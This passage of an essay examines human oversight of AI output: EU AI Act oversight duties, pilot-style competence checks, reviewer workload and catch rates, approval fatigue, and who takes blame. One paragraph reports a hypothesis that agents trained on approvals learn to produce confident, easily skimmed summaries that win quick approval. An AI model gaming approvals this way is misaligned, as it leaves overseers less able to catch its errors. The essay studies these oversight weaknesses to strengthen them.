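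Sánchez proposes regular audits of how well clinicians perform without AI, and records of how often they overrule it. Auditing one doctor on ordinary patients would be too slow, though. To have an 80% chance of noticing a drop from 28% to 22%, a clinic would need about 800 unaided examinations before the drop and 800 after it. The Polish doctors averaged 34 in three months, so collecting 800 would take about six years. Testing a doctor on recorded examinations with known adenomas would be much faster, as would testing a programmer on old bugs.

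Running such a test alongside drills with seeded errors would also show whether reviewers who miss errors lack the skill or just aren't using it. Those who lack it need to spend more time writing and repairing code themselves.

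## What the law and employers require of overseers

The EU AI Act requires some employers to choose competent, trained overseers, and it explicitly mentions automation bias, but it doesn't require employers to test whether their reviewers can catch errors. How many errors those overseers catch depends a good deal on how much time the employer gives them for each output and how it treats them when they object.

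### Three articles of the AI Act

The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop AI systems, from *deployers*, who use them in their work. Three of its articles matter most for overseers. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, softening one of these articles and postponing the other two. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley.

| Article | Who has to act | What they have to do | Applies from |
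|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

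The earlier date is for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, and the later one is for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. High-risk systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that starts using an AI reader for mammograms in early 2028 may therefore never have to follow Article 26 for that system. An ordinary coding assistant isn't high-risk, so only Article 4 covers the programmer at the online shop.

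Article 4 used to require organisations to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" as best they could. They now have to support its development, but needn't guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers reasoned that a strict duty didn't suit every organisation and burdened small ones. Even under the old wording, employers had no duty to measure what their staff knew, according to the European Commission's Q&A, *AI Literacy*. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in its *AI literacy* guidance that the Act requires neither standard training nor a certificate. But it warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if somebody comes to harm, and it advises organisations to keep records of what they did.

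The Act defines AI literacy as the ability to make informed use of AI and an awareness of its opportunities and risks. Productivity training fits that definition about as well as oversight training does. BCG's half-hour overview might well have counted as a suitable measure, but the consultants who took it were no better at catching GPT-4's error. The Commission says staff who write advertisements with ChatGPT should be told about specific risks such as hallucination (made-up content). Such warnings have done little for people who had no easy way to check.

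The European Commission's text of *Article 14* is more specific. It requires a design that enables overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, bring it to a safe halt and "remain aware" of automation bias. The awareness requirement is weak, because explaining automation bias helped Skitka's students only with commission errors and had no measurable effect on professional pilots.

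The article has a stricter rule for AI that identifies people at a distance, for example from camera images. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them catches 60% of the wrong matches, and their mistakes are unrelated, a wrong match gets past both 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The benefit is smaller if the same lookalikes tend to fool both people. National or EU lawmakers can also waive the rule if they consider it disproportionate for police or border control, where a wrong match could do the most harm.

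### What the Act leaves open

The European Commission's text of *Article 26* gives employers no way to tell whether an overseer has the "necessary competence". It sets no exam, minimum length of training or required catch rate, and Article 14 doesn't define effective oversight. A hospital could appoint a radiologist with 20 years' experience, send her on a course and still not know how many of the AI's errors she catches. The hospital can't safely infer this from her experience, since wrong suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment.

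Regulators could require employers to measure both the catch rate and the false alarm rate, perhaps with drills, without setting a target for either. I don't think a fixed catch rate would be a good rule, because an employer could reach 90% by planting easy errors, and a reviewer could reach 100% by rejecting everything. The Commission already had to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, and the omnibus extended that requirement to Article 26. It could use those guidelines to say what evidence of competence it expects.

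### How airlines test pilots

Aviation regulators require regular proof of competence. Under EU rules, airline pilots normally have to pass a proficiency check every six months, in addition to recurrent training. They usually take it in a simulator, where an examiner watches them deal with emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Pilots who fail need more training and must pass another check before they carry passengers again. All airline pilots also need a separate qualification for each type of airliner they fly.

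A hospital could copy much of this. Twice a year, its radiologists could read a set of old scans with AI suggestions, some of them wrong, and those who missed too many of the errors would practise and try again. The hospital could repeat the test whenever it replaced the AI, just as a pilot has to qualify for a new aircraft. This would be expensive because an AI model may be out of date within months, whereas airlines fly the same type of aircraft for decades.

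Regular checks also protect only the skills they cover. American airline pilots take them too, and those in Casner's simulator still had trouble with the mental tasks that automation usually handles. Tests are harder to design for AI overseers because nobody has a comparable list of the errors a language model might make. Pilots' examiners have a fairly stable list of emergencies, and airport screeners at least know that they are looking for bombs, guns and knives.

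### Time, authority and penalties

A test shows how well an overseer can catch errors when she has enough time to check. If the programmer has seven hours a day for reviewing and a proper check takes eight minutes, she can check about 52 outputs a day. If the assistant's output grows from 50 functions a day to 150, she can properly check only about a third of them. If she recognises 75% of the errors in those, her overall catch rate falls to about 26%, although her skill hasn't changed. Article 26 doesn't prevent this, because it requires "necessary support" for overseers but sets no minimum time and leaves employers free to organise their own resources.

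An overseer also needs the power to stop the system and enough warning to use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for AI agents, which can act faster than any person can follow and do things nobody can undo. An employer can require approval before such actions, but the paper also notes that oversight can be costly and can undermine an agent's main attraction, which is that it works by itself. Employers therefore have a reason to require as few approvals as they can.

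A reviewer's criterion may also depend on what happens to her when she rejects the AI's output. The formula for the best criterion includes the costs of a false alarm and a missed error, and she may reasonably consider the consequences for herself rather than for the company or its customers. The table assumes a reviewer with a $d'$ of 2 and an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

| How the reviewer weighs her mistakes | Errors caught | Good outputs rejected |
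|---|---|---|
| A missed error is 10 times as bad as a false alarm | 75% | 9% |
| A false alarm is twice as bad as a missed error | 21% | 0.2% |
| A missed error is 100 times as bad as a false alarm | 97% | 43% |

Suppose the company needs what the first row describes. If colleagues complain whenever she holds up a release, and she rarely hears about the bugs she let through, she may drift towards the second row. If the company sacks people for missing a bug, she may move towards the third and reject nearly half of the good code to protect herself. In experiments, people shift their criterion less than the formula's optimum, so the real differences would probably be smaller. But an employer who punishes rejections could easily cause more missed errors than a course would prevent.

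### What people say they do

Many people already know that they should check AI output. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann et al., 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 Americans by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the respondents, 70% thought generative AI made mistakes at least sometimes. The survey also included an open question about whether people checked AI results, and if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a relevant answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they rarely or never checked.

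These figures are self-reported. Somebody who skims an answer for anything odd can truthfully say that they checked it, and people who don't check may not like to admit it. A quarter of those who answered mentioned comparing the output with other sources. Another 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted something they knew, but Kelley and colleagues note that this doesn't help with errors that look right. One respondent's employer required staff to check every response, and the respondent described using another tool on those that seemed suspect.

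The reasons people gave for not checking resemble the causes of missed errors found in experiments. Some checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the AI. Others thought checking defeated the purpose of using AI, including one who used it "to be quick and that's an extra step". Employers who expect both careful checking and the full time saving from AI are asking for two things these people found hard to combine.

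Respondents disliked being reminded that AI makes mistakes but liked being told to double-check, and some wanted to know how to do it. Kelley and colleagues conclude that companies should avoid vague, repeated warnings and give specific advice. This seems sensible, although the survey measured only what people liked. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, the designs that most helped people resist the AI's wrong advice tended to be the ones they liked least.

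### Whether overseeing agents wears people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the problem is more fundamental than a lack of time. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, following its plan and foreseeing what might go wrong. The agent produces more material than anyone can read. After many requests for permission, people develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying attention to what they are approving. Over time, they also get less practice at the work itself, so they become less able to judge it.

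Mitchell and colleagues add that tired overseers could make the agents worse. If developers train a system on approvals as a sign of success, it may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, because those get approved quickly. The next overseer then has even less reason to look closely. This is a hypothesis, but the same mechanism made errors harder to catch in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

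The paper sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", which overstates the evidence. That evidence is fairly good for people learning a new skill but conflicting for experts. The paper also considers the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents may be changing too fast for people to adapt. The difference between search engines and agents is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

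Many of the proposals would make sense even if no skill were lost. Developers could limit what an agent may do without permission, so that people make fewer, more important decisions. They could group related actions into one review and let software check whatever doesn't need judgement. They could also ask overseers to record their own view first, or to state the assumption an approval rests on. The experiment on AI-written plans gave that last idea only weak support.

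According to this account, employers should have staff regularly do the work without AI, and train them to evaluate AI output and notice when their own attention is fading. Employers should also enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, share long sessions among several overseers and drop targets for the volume of output. Nobody should review output if they benefit from its approval. At the online shop, a colleague would therefore review the instalment function instead of the programmer who asked for it. The colleague would have less reason to let it through, but might need longer to understand what it is for.

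Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. But reviewers may also speed up as they gain experience, and planted errors would help distinguish this from fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data to judge performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure. For example, a reviewer who knows that short reviews look bad can leave a review open while doing something else.

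### Who takes the blame

A more cynical view is that human oversight mainly gives organisations someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, when an automated system fails, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation, even if they had little control over what it did. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what oversight rules expect of them, so the rules can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable.

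The evidence on catch rates strongly supports this objection. The programmer with 150 functions a day to review will miss about three in four errors and approve the code that contains them. AI companies add to the problem when they tell users to double-check everything. Mitchell and colleagues say that oversight now falls almost entirely on users, who have hardly any of the tools they need for it.

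A common argument is that some decisions need an accountable person, however good the AI is. On this view, someone who loses a lawsuit should be able to ask a human for reasons, and that human should have the power to change the decision. The AI Act applies this principle to some police work. Police may not make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone based solely on the output of an AI system that identifies people from recordings after the event.

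This is a good argument for having a person decide, but it doesn't justify blaming that person for every error they miss. It's fair to hold a court attorney responsible for a ruling on a file they had time to read, but if they have four minutes for 55 pages, whoever set that pace should be responsible for some of the mistakes. The Act puts its duties on providers and deployers rather than on individual overseers. That is right for most of those duties, but an employer can still blame the reviewer internally.

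Green would require government agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before relying on them to do it. A measured catch rate would be such evidence, and it could protect reviewers as well as the public. If a company knows that its reviewers catch 26% of errors at their current workload and changes nothing, it can't plausibly blame the next missed error on one programmer's carelessness.
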